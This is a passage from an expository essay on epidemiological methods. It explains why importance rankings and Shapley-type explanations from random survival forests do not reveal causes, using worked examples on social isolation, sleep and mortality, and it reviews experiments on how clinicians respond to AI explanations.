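Sleep is then a mediator, a step on the path from isolation to death. Ending the isolation would leave only a third of those 400 people sleeping badly, lower their death rate from 32.5% to 20%, and prevent 50 deaths.

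Every number in the table is the same as before. Forests grown on the two studies would be identical, and so would every importance score, whether the researcher shuffled isolation, shuffled it among similar patients or left it out. Yet ending isolation would prevent no deaths in one study and 50 in the other. No refinement of the score could be used to distinguish the two studies, because they differ in what causes what, and the data do not record that.

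Recording sleep reduces isolation's added predictive value to zero, just as recording frailty did. In the frailty example, zero was also isolation's causal effect, but in the sleep example, a health service that concluded that isolation doesn't matter would miss the chance to save 50 people.

The same variable may be both a confounder and a mediator, and researchers have to decide how to treat it. Miao, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness and Social Isolation with Risk of Incident Non-alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease*, followed 405,073 people in the UK Biobank for a median of 13.6 years. Their analysis shows the difficulty, although the outcome was a liver disease, not death. With adjustment for age and sex, isolated people had 1.53 times the hazard of the others. When the researchers also adjusted for body mass index, smoking, exercise, sleep duration, existing illnesses and several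 other factors, the ratio fell to 1.15.

They then treated some of the same variables as mediators, and estimated that sleeping too little or too much accounted for 8.1% of the link between isolation and the disease and 10.5% of the link for loneliness. They calculated these percentages by comparing the hazard ratio with and without the variable in the model, which can't distinguish a mediator from a confounder. In the example of frail and isolated people above, this method would conclude that frailty "mediates" 100% of the effect of isolation, though isolation has no effect.

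Miao and colleagues measured isolation and sleep at the same visit, so their data can't establish which came first. If isolation disturbs sleep, the adjusted estimate of 1.15 is too low, because adjusting for sleep removed part of isolation's effect. If poor health disturbs sleep and also keeps people at home, the adjustment was needed, and even 1.15 may be too high.

### Illness that comes first

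Reverse causation means that the outcome, or the illness leading to it, changes the predictor. Time in bed, the top single sleep measure in the 2019 study by Wallace and colleagues, is a likely example because heart failure or an undiagnosed cancer can make people go to bed early.

Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, give a clearer case. Cancer patients often develop blood clots in their veins, and one model for predicting these clots uses two variables selected from twenty candidates, the site of the tumor and the concentration of D-dimer in the blood. D-dimer, a protein, is an excellent predictor because it appears in the blood only after clotting has begun, so lowering it would do nothing for the patient.

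As a precaution, researchers often leave out the first years of follow-up, reasoning that people who were already dying at the start will mostly have died by then. Miao and colleagues repeated their analysis without the first two years and then without the first five. They also found a stronger association among people who had no chronic illness when they joined (a hazard ratio of 1.35), which is some evidence against the idea that isolation merely results from existing disease.

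Excluding early deaths works better for a fast cancer than for heart failure or dementia, which can restrict what a person can do for ten years before death. In *Social Isolation and Mortality in Older Adults in Sweden*, Wolde and Miao Jonasson (2025) name reverse causation as a weakness of an earlier Swedish study with five years of follow-up, and argue that their own ten years strengthen the causal case. But longer follow-up still leaves the early deaths in the data, and someone already isolated by illness at the start may well live another eight years.

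### Strong causes with low scores

Besides crediting a predictor with an effect it lacks, a reader can dismiss a cause because its score is low, as could happen with smoking in the 2019 sleep study. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 people have an uncommon exposure, such as asbestos at work, and 9 of them die, compared with 241 of the other 990. The C-index from this exposure alone is about 0.517, so its importance is 0.017, about a fifth of the 0.08 for isolation. Yet if nobody had been exposed, six or seven more people would have lived.

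A cause that everyone in a study shares has an importance score of zero. In a study of lifelong heavy smokers, shuffling the smoking answers would not change the forest's predictions, so the forest would rank age and family history above smoking.

### Care that hides the risk

Treatment can also make a dangerous condition look safe. Caruana (2017) describes a project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and admit the others to the hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method, which produces readable rules, produced one that predicted lower risk for patients with a history of asthma.

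The pattern was real because patients with asthma tended to seek help sooner, and hospitals considered them very high-risk, treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. The treatment worked well enough that fewer of them died. The researchers assumed the neural network had learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it there. They chose logistic regression for use on patients because anyone could read and correct its coefficients.

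Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die without intensive care and 5% would die with it, and that 10% of other pneumonia patients die. If every patient with asthma gets intensive care, the recorded death rates are 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the others. A hospital that used these figures to send patients with asthma home would raise their death rate from 5% to 20%, because the 5% rate depends on intensive care.

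The problem would have been even harder to see with an importance score than with the neural network. Asthma would have a positive score because it helps to predict who dies, but the score does not show whether a variable raises or lowers the predicted risk, so a reader would probably assume that asthma raised it.

Years later, a more transparent model showed the same pattern for chest pain and heart disease, according to the conference abstract in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. In an interview with the *North Carolina Medical Journal*, Caruana gave the example of a 105-year-old with asthma, heart disease and a blocked airway whom such a model would rate as low-risk. Whether this is an error depends on how the model is used. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model good for health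 insurers, who need to know what happens to patients under current care, but thinks it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

### What "changing it" means

Even a predictor that does cause death may not be a useful target. Some predictors, such as age, cannot be changed, and others can be changed in several ways. "Reducing isolation" could mean a weekly phone call, a lunch club or moving in with a daughter, and these may have different effects. The people in a cohort who were not isolated mostly had a spouse or long-standing friends rather than any of these.

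An alarm clock and a successful heart operation can both shorten time in bed by an hour. A forest has one column for hours in bed, so it would predict the same change in risk for both.

Smoking also does some lasting damage. If a man of 75 quits after 50 years, his lungs don't become like those of someone who never smoked, so the difference in risk between smokers and people who have never smoked is larger than the benefit of stopping.

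### The Table 2 fallacy

Researchers made the same mistake with regression models long before random forests existed. The second table in a medical paper often lists a coefficient for every variable in the model, each adjusted for all the others, and readers treat each coefficient as the effect of its variable. Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named this the Table 2 fallacy in 2013. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that this reading fails because one model applies the same set of adjustments to every variable, although each would need its own.

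Arnold and colleagues use the effect of chemotherapy on blood clots to show how to choose adjustment variables. Age, sex, tumor site and tumor size influence both the decision to give chemotherapy and the risk of a clot, so the model must include them. It must leave out platelet count, because chemotherapy affects the risk of a clot partly by changing platelet count. With these choices, the coefficient for chemotherapy estimates its total effect if the causal assumptions are right.

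The coefficient for tumor size in that model does not estimate the effect of tumor size. A large tumor raises the risk of a clot partly by making chemotherapy more likely, and adjusting for chemotherapy removes that part. To estimate the effect, the researcher needs a second model without chemotherapy. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, advises against reporting the coefficients of the adjustment variables.

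Relabeling the table does not change the regression results. A regression on isolation and sleep would give isolation a coefficient of zero and bad sleep an extra risk of 30 percentage points, and a regression on isolation and frailty would give the same two numbers. Concluding from the zero that isolation has no effect would be correct in one study but would lead to 50 avoidable deaths in the other.

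Conditional and drop-and-refit scores also measure what each predictor adds to all the others. Reading a ranking of these scores as a ranking of effects is therefore the Table 2 fallacy, with importance scores in place of regression coefficients. The mistake is easier to make with forests because researchers often include every available variable without asking which ones come before the others. Arnold and colleagues advise against ranking predictors' contributions to a prediction model in almost all cases.

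### Living alone and the risk of death

The American Cancer Society published a study of living alone in October 2026, based on a national health survey linked to death records. Breen (2026) reports in *This Lifestyle Factor Was Linked To A 27% Higher Mortality Risk* that the study included 598,023 American adults who joined between 1998 and 2018 and were followed for up to 22 years. People under 65 who lived alone had a 22% higher risk of death than those who lived with others. From 65 on, the risk was 6% higher.

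| Cause of death | Extra risk, ages 18 to 64 | Extra risk, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 22% | 6% |
| Suicide | 58% | 103% |
| Heart disease | 41% | 11% |
| Injuries | 27% | 16% |

The 27% in the title of Breen's article matches the figures for injuries and for colorectal cancer in the younger group, not the figure for all deaths.

Differences in social background, lifestyle, access to care and existing illness accounted for 57.1% of the gap in deaths among the younger adults and 85.4% among the older ones. Hyunjung Lee, the lead author, concluded that "living alone is not necessarily harmful" and noted that the extra deaths were concentrated among people who were already ill or had other high-risk exposures.

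These percentages do not separate the part of the gap that living alone causes from the rest. Some of the factors probably came before the living arrangement, as when someone loses a job and then a marriage because of illness. Others may have come after it, as when nobody at home notices a symptom or insists on a doctor's appointment. If living alone leads people to miss checkups, some of the "explained" 57.1% is an effect of living alone. The unexplained remainder isn't evidence of an effect, because it includes the influence of factors the survey measured badly or not at all.

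The small difference among older people could be partly an illusion if the frailest move in with relatives, as they may have done in the New Zealand sleep study.

In the American Cancer Society's list of *Press Releases*, the line under the study's title refers to interventions to "reduce adverse effects of social isolation". But the researchers measured living alone, and many people who live alone are not isolated. The headline of Thompson's (2026) news report, *Living Alone Riskier For Young And Middle-Aged Adults Than Seniors, Study Indicates*, also presents living alone as the source of the danger, while the report's summary gives lifestyle and health problems a significant role.

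Some of the researchers' advice doesn't depend on the causal question. They propose more screening for mental illness among people who live alone, which makes sense if these people die by suicide more often and if the screening leads to treatment that works. Living alone only has to identify who needs help, as a raised D-dimer identifies people who may have a clot.

### What cohorts, genes and trials show

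In cohort studies, isolated and lonely people consistently die somewhat earlier. Wolde and Miao Jonasson followed 36,490 Swedes aged 56 to 95 and found that those with the fewest social contacts had a hazard of death 1.17 times that of those with the most (95% interval 1.09 to 1.27). In *Gender-Specific Population Attributable Fractions for Cardiovascular Disease and All-Cause Mortality*, the ratio for living completely alone was 1.21 in older women and 1.15 in older men. Only the ratio for women was statistically significant, but the two are so close that there is little reason to think the sexes differ.

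Harvard Health Publishing's *Loneliness linked to cognitive decline and early death* describes a July 2026 analysis of 11 long-term studies, covering 175,070 people aged 50 and over in 18 countries. The analysis linked earlier death more strongly to feeling lonely than to being alone.

Such consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because frailty accompanies isolation in every country and would bias all the studies in the same direction. A modest difference in unrecorded illness could also produce a ratio of 1.17. Suppose that 30% of isolated people and 15% of others have an unrecorded illness that multiplies the risk of death by 2.5. The average risk is then 1.45 times a healthy person's among isolated people and 1.225 times among the others. The ratio between the groups is 1.18, even if isolation has no effect.

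*Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States* matched lonely patients with similar patients who were not recorded as lonely, and found higher mortality among the lonely patients after one, three and five years. It calls loneliness a "risk marker" and recommends research into whether screening and treatment would lower the risk. This caution is justified because the main analysis identified loneliness from diagnostic codes in medical records, including those for social exclusion and burnout, and a doctor is more likely to enter such a code for a patient who comes in often.

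Genetic studies can deal with reverse causation through Mendelian randomization, which uses gene variants that make people slightly more prone to a trait such as loneliness. People get their genes at conception, so a later illness can't alter them. If loneliness causes a disease, people with more of these variants should get the disease more often. The comparison is valid only if the variants affect the disease through loneliness alone, but many also influence depression or body weight.

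A 2024 analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* compared genetic evidence with ordinary cohort results. Loneliness was associated with higher rates of 30 diseases, 26 of which had genetic data. For 20 of those 26, including heart disease and type 2 diabetes, there was no significant genetic evidence that loneliness was a cause. The analysis looked at diseases rather than deaths, and genetic tests often lack the power to detect small effects. Genetic studies of sleep have supported short sleep as a cause of heart disease more often than long sleep, which fits the suspicion that long hours in bed are largely a symptom of illness.

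Only a randomized trial can make the groups alike on things that nobody measured. ENRICHD, an American trial, assigned 2,481 people who had recently had a heart attack, and who were depressed or had little social support, to psychological therapy or usual care. Depression and support improved more in the therapy group. After an average of 29 months, 75.8% of that group and 75.9% of the usual-care group were alive without another heart attack. The trial shows that improving a strong predictor of death need not prevent deaths. But the improvements were modest and the therapy did not cure isolation, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from company.

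The SAVE trial of sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, had a similar result. In this trial, published in 2016, half of 2,717 patients with heart disease or a previous stroke received a machine that keeps the airway open at night. After nearly four years, 17.0% of that group had died of cardiovascular disease or had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 15.4% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients used the machine for only about 3.3 hours a night, which may be too little to help.

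Trials with death as the outcome are rare partly because they need many participants. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in ten-year mortality from 20% to 18%, researchers would need about 6,000 people in each group, and those assigned to spend less time in bed would have to keep it up for years.

Without such trials, some researchers simulate them. Boston University describes an analysis that used machine learning to estimate that, if nobody were socially isolated, the gap in survival time between people with more and less education or income would narrow by up to 37 days on average. The calculation predicts isolated people's survival from that of otherwise similar people who are not isolated. In the frailty example, if frailty were not recorded, the same calculation would predict that 50 lives would be saved. The American Cancer Society's researchers were more cautious in 2018. According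 to the society's *Study Links Social Isolation to Higher Risk of Death*, tackling isolation "holds promise if studies show interventions are effective".

### Rankings as a source of hypotheses

Researchers who publish rankings often say they meant only to suggest what to study next, not to prove causes, and this is a reasonable defense. A forest can go through hundreds of variables without anyone deciding beforehand which matter or what shape the relationship has, and it can turn up something nobody would have thought to test. Even the misleading asthma rule suggested a good hypothesis. If the sickest-looking patients did best, early and aggressive treatment was probably saving lives.

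But a ranking is a poor way to choose which hypotheses to test, because common proxies tend to rank above rare causes. Researchers who ran trials in order of rank would start with isolation in the frailty example and might never get to asbestos. They would choose better by considering what is known about mechanisms and whether there is a practical way to change the factor.

A hypothesis also needs evidence from outside the study that suggested it. Many papers follow their forest with a Cox model fitted to the same people, and present the significant hazard ratios as confirmation. The same proxies will predict risk in the Cox model, because the same confounders are unmeasured. Splitting the sample, as Aschwanden and colleagues did, guards against chance patterns but does not remove confounding by frailty, which is present in both halves.

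The defense also fails if a paper calls its ranking a list of hypotheses in the methods section but recommends sleep programs in the conclusion. A usable hypothesis would specify a group, a change and a period, so that a trial could prove it wrong. An example is that people over 70 who cut their time in bed from ten hours to eight will be less likely to die in the next five years.

### Methods that estimate an effect

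When a trial is impossible, researchers can still plan an observational study as if it were one. This approach, called target trial emulation, comes mainly from the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins. The researchers first write the protocol of the trial they would like to run, and then follow it as closely as existing records allow. For time in bed, it might look like this:

- **Who takes part:** people over 70 who spend at least ten hours in bed and have no diagnosis of heart failure, cancer or dementia.
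- **What they do:** cut their time in bed to eight hours within three months, or carry on as before.
- **When the clock starts:** on the day a person qualifies, for both groups.
- **What counts:** death from any cause within five years.
- **What the researchers adjust for:** health, mood and circumstances as measured before that day.

Specifying the emulated trial prevents several errors. A forest compares people who have spent eight hours in bed for decades with people who have spent ten, while the emulated trial compares people who cut down their time in bed with people who didn't. Fixing the start of follow-up also keeps researchers from adjusting for mediators, since they use only measurements from before the change. But people's reasons for cutting down can still bias the result. If they did so because they were recovering from an illness, they would live longer anyway, and researchers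 would wrongly attribute their longer survival to spending less time in bed.

To adjust for the measured differences, researchers often weight each person by one over the probability of their situation, given those differences. In the frailty example, 60% of frail people are isolated, so each isolated frail person counts as 1/0.6 people, and each isolated person who is not frail counts as 1/0.2. The weighted deaths are 120/0.6 + 10/0.2 = 250 per 1,000 among isolated people and 80/0.4 + 40/0.8 = 250 per 1,000 among the others. The estimated effect of isolation is zero, which is correct. Without a record of frailty, the calculation assigns everyone the same 40% chance of being isolated and gives 325 and 200 deaths per 1,000, a false effect of 125 deaths per 1,000.

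Causal survival forests, introduced in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects with right-censored data via causal survival forests* (2020), combine this kind of adjustment with trees. They estimate

τ(x) = average of [survival time with the treatment − survival time without it], among people with characteristics x

The data contain at most one of each person's two survival times, with and without treatment, and neither for censored patients. *Quantifying uncertainty of individualized treatment effects in right-censored survival data* (2025) describes how a causal survival forest handles this. The method first estimates each person's chances of receiving the treatment and of leaving observation early, and uses both to correct the recorded outcomes. It then grows trees on the corrected outcomes, splitting each group where the treatment effect differs most, whereas an ordinary survival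 forest splits where survival differs most. It uses one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects, so that chance patterns in the first part don't exaggerate the estimates.

The researcher has to name one treatment in advance, so a causal survival forest can't rank 47 predictors by how much changing each would improve survival. The method also assumes that the study recorded every confounder and that censoring is independent of survival. If nobody recorded frailty, it would find the same false effect of isolation as the weighting did. Its inventors demonstrated it on ACTG175, a randomized trial of HIV drugs, where random assignment prevents confounding.

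Software for causal forests also reports importance scores, which are just as easy to misread. They rank predictors by how much the treatment's effect varies with them. In a study of visits to isolated people, a high score for age would mean that visits help one age group more than another, while a low score would be consistent with visits helping everyone equally.

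## Whether the scores explain one patient's risk

An importance score for a whole forest can't show why one patient's predicted risk is high (question 3), because it is an average over pairs of patients. Each person who died appears in only 750 of the 187,500 pairs in the frailty example, or 0.4%. If a forest used isolation for one widow who died and for nobody else, the importance of isolation would be at most 0.004.

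Conversely, the top-ranked predictor can have no bearing on a patient's prediction. Suppose another study has 1,000 people, 50 of them with advanced cancer. Half of each group, with and without cancer, is over 75. Within five years, 80% of those with cancer die, whatever their age. Among the others, 40% of those over 75 and 10% of the younger people die. A forest that has learned these risks separates the people with cancer and then splits only the others by age.

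With the Brier score as the error measure, age has an importance of 0.043 and cancer 0.031. Age ranks first because it matters for 950 people, while cancer distinguishes only 50 from the rest. Yet a woman of 82 with advanced cancer has a predicted risk of 80%, and it would still be 80% if she were 60. A doctor who explained her risk in the order of the ranking would begin with her age, which doesn't affect her predicted risk.

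In *SurvSHAP(t)* (2022), Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues grew a survival forest on data from 299 patients with heart failure in Pakistan. Ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, and serum creatinine, a marker of kidney function, had almost equal forest-wide importance scores (0.0456 and 0.0454). One or the other was the most important predictor in 260 individual predictions. If the analysis covered all 299 patients, another predictor was the most important for the remaining 39 (13%).

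### Shapley values

The most common method for explaining a single prediction is the Shapley value. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a joint effort among the participants, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to prediction models in 2017 under the name SHAP. The calculation starts from the average prediction for everyone in the study, then fills in the patient's values one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. For values not yet filled in, it averages the prediction over other people's values.

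The size of a step depends on what the computer has already revealed, so it goes through every possible order and averages the steps:

share of x = average, over all orders, of (prediction just after revealing x − prediction just before)

In the cancer example, the average prediction is 27.75%. For the woman of 82, revealing only her age raises it to 42%, because 5% of people over 75 have a risk of 80% and the other 95% have a risk of 40%. The two predictors can be revealed in either order, and the table gives the change in the prediction at each step, in percentage points.

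| Order | Step for age | Step for cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then cancer | +14.25 | +38 |
| Cancer, then age | 0 | +52.25 |
| Average (the Shapley values) | +7.1 | +45.1 |

The two shares add up to the difference between the average of 27.75% and her 80%. The method's main attraction is that the shares add up in this way. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a patient with a 15% risk in a population where the average is 10%. Age might account for +2 percentage points, blood pressure for +4 and current medications for −1.

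But the woman's age got a share of 7 points even though it makes no difference to her prediction. For a woman of 60 with the same cancer and the same 80% risk, the shares are −7.1 for age and +59.4 for cancer. A chart of these shares would show age raising one woman's risk and lowering the other's, although both would have the same risk at any age. The arithmetic is correct because it compares each woman with the average participant, for whom age does matter. Krzyziński and colleagues warn that the values can mislead when a model is not additive, that is, when the effect of one predictor depends on another. Forests are often not additive, and a common reason for choosing them is that they can capture such patterns.

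The shares also depend on the comparison group. If the computer averaged only over other patients with advanced cancer, both shares would be zero, because the woman's risk is the same as theirs.

Exact calculation is slow. With 17 predictors there are about 356 trillion possible orders, so programs sample some of them or use shortcuts that exploit the structure of the trees.

### Two ways to hide a value

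When predictors are correlated, the shares depend on how the computer fills in the hidden values. In the frailty example, 40% of frail people and 10% of the others die, for an average of 25%. If a forest splits only on frailty, it predicts a 40% risk for a widow who is frail and isolated, so her shares must add up to 15 points, the difference between her risk and the average.

| Where the computer finds hidden values | Isolation | Frailty |
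|---|---|---|
| Anybody in the study | 0 | +15 |
| Only people who match the values already revealed | +3.75 | +11.25 |

Under the second rule, revealing that the widow is isolated raises the prediction from 25% to 32.5%, because three quarters of isolated people are frail. Isolation therefore receives a share even though the forest never uses it. The first rule avoids this, but when a forest uses both predictors, that rule requires predictions for combinations that few real patients have, so the forest must again extrapolate. Krzyziński and colleagues define their shares by the second rule and note that the usual estimation method can mislead when variables depend on each other. Researchers who report Shapley values should state which rule their software followed.

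Neither rule measures what would change the risk (question 4). In the version of this example where isolation causes bad sleep and bad sleep causes death, sleep replaces frailty in the table and every number stays the same. Ending the isolation would lower isolated people's risk by 12.5 points on average, but isolation's share would still be 0 or 3.75.

### Shares that change over time

A survival forest predicts a curve, and dividing up a single summary of it hides when each predictor matters. SurvSHAP(t), the method of Krzyziński and colleagues, calculates the shares at each time when somebody in the study had the event, so that at every such time t

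patient's chance of being alive = average chance of being alive + sum of the patient's shares

Suppose that the widow has recently had a heart attack, and that her age is the only other predictor.

| | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of being alive | 95% | 75% |
| Share for the heart attack | −8 | −5 |
| Share for age | −2 | −20 |
| The widow's chance of being alive | 85% | 50% |

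The heart attack dominates the first year, and age dominates later. Because the method divides up survival instead of risk, a negative share means a worse outlook, whereas in most SHAP charts it means a better one. To rank predictors for one patient, the method adds up the absolute size of each predictor's share over the whole follow-up. An operation that was dangerous for a month and protective for years would rank high, but the total would not show that its effect had changed direction.

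Krzyziński and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated patients. One predictor had an effect that changed over time, and another was pure noise. In a survival forest, the changing predictor's share was positive for at least 5% of the follow-up and negative for at least 5% in 95% of patients. In a Cox model, which does not allow such a change, this happened for none. The noise predictor's share also changed sign in this way for 48% of patients in the forest, but it stayed close to zero throughout, so a change of sign is meaningless without checking how large the shares are. The forest also assigned part of the changing effect to other predictors.

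SurvSHAP, a different method from SurvSHAP(t), explains groups of patients with similar predicted survival, not individuals, according to the 2024 review *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*.

### A simple model around one patient

Another approach is to replace the forest, in the neighborhood of one patient, with a model that people can read. LIME does this for ordinary predictions, usually with a linear model. Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov (2020), in *SurvLIME*, adapted it to survival by using a Cox model, in four steps:

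1. Create many artificial patients whose values differ slightly from the real patient's.
2. Send them through the forest and record the cumulative hazard curve for each.
3. Give more weight to the artificial patients who are most like the real one.
4. Find the Cox coefficients whose curves come closest, on weighted average, to the forest's curves.

The coefficients then describe how the forest's predictions change near this patient. If all the artificial patients had cancer, like the woman, the coefficient for age would be zero, as a doctor would expect.

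The Cox model, however, assumes proportional hazards. *SurvBeX* (2023) points out that hazards may not be proportional even in a small neighborhood, and replaces the Cox model with an estimator that does not make this assumption. The Cox coefficients also depend on units, so Krzyziński and colleagues multiply each one by the patient's value before ranking. For age, this in effect compares the patient with somebody aged zero. With a coefficient of 0.05 per year, an age of 78 would count for 3.9, while living alone, with a coefficient of 1, would count for only 1.

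They then compared the two methods on data simulated from a Cox model, where the right ranking for each patient was known. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, SurvSHAP(t) scored 0.92 and 0.75 on two data sets, and SurvLIME scored 0.76 and 0.45. For forests the right ranking was not known, so the researchers used the forest-wide permutation ranking as the standard. That is a doubtful test of a method for single patients, because in the cancer example a method that gave everybody the forest-wide ranking would be wrong about the 50 people with cancer.

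LIME and Shapley values can give different reasons for the same prediction. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained an ordinary random forest to predict heart disease and used both methods to explain its prediction for one patient, number 22. The forest predicted a risk of about 34% for this patient, compared with an average of about 53%.

| Predictor | Shapley value | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Type of chest pain | −0.15 | −0.02 |
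| ST slope, a feature of the heart tracing during exercise | +0.14 | +0.19 |
| No chest pain during exercise | not given | −0.13 |

Shapley values attribute this patient's low risk mainly to the type of chest pain, while LIME attributes it mainly to the absence of pain during exercise. Both may be right, because Shapley values explain how the patient's predicted risk differs from the average prediction, and LIME estimates the effect of small changes to the patient's values. LIME draws its artificial patients at random, so a second run can give a different explanation.

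### What explanations are supposed to do

*Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (Estrella, Capdevila and colleagues, 2026) reviews 65 studies that applied machine learning to habits such as exercise, diet and sleep. Random forests were the most common algorithm. Only 22 of the studies (34%) used a dedicated explanation method, of which 21 used Shapley values and one used LIME.

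Supporters expect these methods to make models trustworthy, expose errors, lead to medical discoveries and help doctors and patients decide together. Interpreting a model's predictions can't ensure that they are reliable and accurate, although Cottin, Zulian and colleagues (2024), in *MS-CPFI*, write that it is essential for this. Shapley values add up to the prediction whether it is right or wrong. If the forest had mistakenly given the woman with cancer a risk of 10%, the shares would add up to 10%.

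A doctor's stated trust is also not a good guide to what the doctor will do. In research that the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi described in a 2020 talk (summarized in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*), medical experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their decisions as much as advice they believed came from a person.

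Like forest-wide rankings, Shapley values can suggest hypotheses. They are better at it in one respect, because they show the direction of an association and the patients in whom it is strong. They are also easier to mistake for causes, since a statement such as "living alone adds 5 points to your risk" sounds like a finding about the patient. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may wrongly assume causality when a system explains its predictions. Estrella and colleagues conclude that the methods can support personalized interventions if the data are accurate, but accurate data would not be enough, because isolation can be a proxy for frailty however well researchers measure it.

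*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that effective explanations would improve the exchange of information between doctor and patient in shared decisions, though it finds all current approaches somewhat unsatisfactory. The widow who learns that living alone adds 5 points will probably ask whether she should move in with her daughter, and the doctor can't answer that from her Shapley values.

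The claim that explanations expose errors has been tested the most. In 2021, Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods offer "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. Their main example, the heat map, colors the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. It doesn't show what the model found there, so the doctor has to guess whether the prediction had a sensible basis, and people tend to guess in the model's favor. The explanation is also an approximation that can itself be wrong. They concluded that explanations help developers check a model's general behavior, and that doctors should rely on thorough validation in varied groups of patients.

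### Experiments with clinicians

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

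The clinicians judged two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate for three of the six, and the researchers had deliberately biased it for the other three. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, and those for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The clinicians' accuracy without help was 73.0%, and the table gives the changes from that figure in percentage points.

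| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered 2.3 of the lost points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The whole gain could be due to chance, but the interval also includes a benefit large enough to recover more than half of the lost points. The experiment therefore shows that heat maps are not a dependable safeguard, even when they point at the wrong part of the body, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

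The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's prediction and to 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The further increase with the heat map was not statistically significant.

A larger study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports two experiments on skin images. In one, 623 members of the public decided whether 12 moles were melanomas, with and without a model's help, in either order. The researchers chose the images so that the model was always right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only the prediction and its confidence, while others also saw heat maps, similar images or a written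 explanation from a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| What participants saw | Model right | Model wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people follow the model more, whether or not it was right. They helped overall because the model was right 83% of the time. If the effects in the table stayed the same, people would do worse with explanations than with predictions alone once the model was right less than about 58% of the time. A patient with a chatbot's explanation has no way of knowing whether the model is accurate enough for the explanation to help, which weakens the case for explanations as an aid to shared decisions.

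In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in photographs of many skin conditions. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with a written explanation as well. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant, so Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a university news report, has little basis for stating that clinicians did best without explanations.

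Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians resisted the model's errors. But those physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so wrong advice could not lower it as much as it could for the clinicians in the respiratory experiment, who started at 73%. The resistance may partly reflect how hard the task was. The written explanations had one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Both physicians and the public did worse on cases the model got wrong when they saw its answer before forming their own, so a hospital could probably reduce the harm by having doctors commit to a diagnosis first.

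All these experiments used images, whereas a survival forest works with age, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a more similar case, in which intensive-care doctors read about patients in tables and graphs and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They chose with no advice, with other doctors' doses, with an AI's recommendation, or with the recommendation and the importance of each predictor behind it. Showing the importances with the recommendation changed the doctors' doses no more than showing the recommendation alone.

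In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, intensive-care doctors treated simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and received safe or unsafe dosing advice with explanations. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not spend more time on the explanations for the unsafe ones. They seem to have judged the dose against what they knew.

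### Replies to the false-hope argument

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) answer Ghassemi's group and other critics. They argue that the problem of guessing what an explanation means applies mostly to images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. A doctor who sees that body mass index and glucose in a health record drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense for the patient.

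This is a fair point about legibility, but a legible explanation can still mislead. Most doctors would have found low body mass index a sensible reason for a high predicted risk after bypass surgery, though kidney disease may have been the actual cause. Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations have causal meaning only if the model is causal.

Their stronger argument is that developers can both explain a model and validate it. Thorough validation should be the default, and explanations can help developers discard a clinically implausible model before an expensive trial. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives an example of what explanations can reveal. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care relied on records of a priest's visit. The visit is an excellent predictor, and validation at the same hospital would probably have confirmed the model's accuracy, but the model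 could fail wherever religious customs differ. Padmanabhan and colleagues mention a pneumonia model that relied on hospital-specific marks on X-rays.

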